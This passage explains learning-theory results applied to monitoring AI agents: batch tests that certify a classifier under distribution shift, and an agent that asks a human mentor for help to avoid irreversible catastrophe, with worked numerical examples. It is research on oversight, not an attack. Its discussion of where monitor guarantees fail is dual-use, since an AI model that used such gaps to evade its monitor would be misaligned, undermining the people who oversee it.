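Another approach, introduced by Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Arsen Vasilyan in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), is to accept or refuse a whole batch of inputs. The learner receives labelled inputs from training and unlabelled inputs from deployment, and runs a test on them. If the test passes, the learner's classifier must have a low error rate in deployment. The test must also pass with high probability when the distribution of inputs hasn't changed, which rules out a learner that refuses every batch.

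A threshold on a line shows how this is possible without new labels. Suppose the correct verdict is "harmless" for inputs below some unknown number and "misbehaviour" for inputs above it, and the labels place that number between 0.412 and 0.415. Any classifier that puts its threshold in this gap is right about every input outside it. The developer can measure what share of deployment inputs fall inside the gap. If the share is 1%, the classifier's error rate across all deployment inputs is at most 1%, however different they are from the training data.

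The region of doubt grows with the number of variables. Suppose the correct rule flags everything on one side of a plane through the origin, the inputs are 100 independent standard normal variables, and the labels determine the direction of the plane to within an angle of 0.01 radians. The classifier then errs on at most 0.3% of inputs like those in training. But an input is in doubt if at least one tilt of the plane within that angle would change its classification, and because the plane can tilt in many directions, about 8% of the training distribution is in doubt. To reduce this share to 1%, the developer needs to know the direction about eight times as precisely.

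Klivans and colleagues found efficient algorithms for rules of this kind and for several others, including small decision trees. They assume that the training inputs follow a normal distribution or are uniformly random bit strings, while the deployment inputs may follow any distribution. Text follows neither training distribution. A failed test also leaves the developer with no guarantee for any input in the batch, even the familiar ones.

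### Asking for help

An agent that has to act immediately cannot wait for a batch, but it may be able to ask for help. Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell analyse this possibility in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025). In each round, an agent receives an input and either chooses an action or asks a mentor. Each action has some chance of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe in that round. The agent doesn't observe these chances, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. It also knows a slope limit, which means that an action the mentor recommended for one input is nearly as safe for similar inputs.

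Plaut and colleagues first prove that this is not enough, because in general an agent must either keep asking in a fixed share of rounds or face near-certain catastrophe in some environment. Their argument resembles the one with the tents. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is completely safe. The other action causes a catastrophe with a probability equal to the distance from the input to the nearest end of the section, which averages 0.000025.

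An agent that may ask 1,000 questions can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000, it chooses the wrong action half the time on average. Over a million rounds, the chances of catastrophe in each round add up to about 11, and the agent has about a one in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. Each risk is tiny, but the slope limit alone can't keep the total small over so many rounds.

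The result changes if the agent knows more about how the mentor decides. Suppose the agent knows that the mentor chooses one action below a threshold and another above it, but doesn't know the threshold. The agent asks only when an input falls between the highest input known to be below the threshold and the lowest known to be above it, and it never makes a mistake. In round $t$, a random input lands in this gap with probability at most $2/t$, so over a million rounds the agent asks at most 29 questions on average.

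An adversary who chose every input could always place it inside the gap, so the agent would have to ask every time. Plaut and colleagues therefore require either that inputs not concentrate too heavily in small regions or that the class of possible mentors be simple enough to learn even from adversarial inputs. Threshold mentors are covered only under the first condition. Under either condition, they give an algorithm that makes two quantities approach zero as the number of rounds grows: the share of rounds in which the agent asks, and its added risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor.

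For a monitor, the mentor would be a human reviewer who judges doubtful transcripts before the agent's actions take effect. The reviewer would have to be available whenever a question arises, and the guarantee would not cover the reviewer's mistakes.
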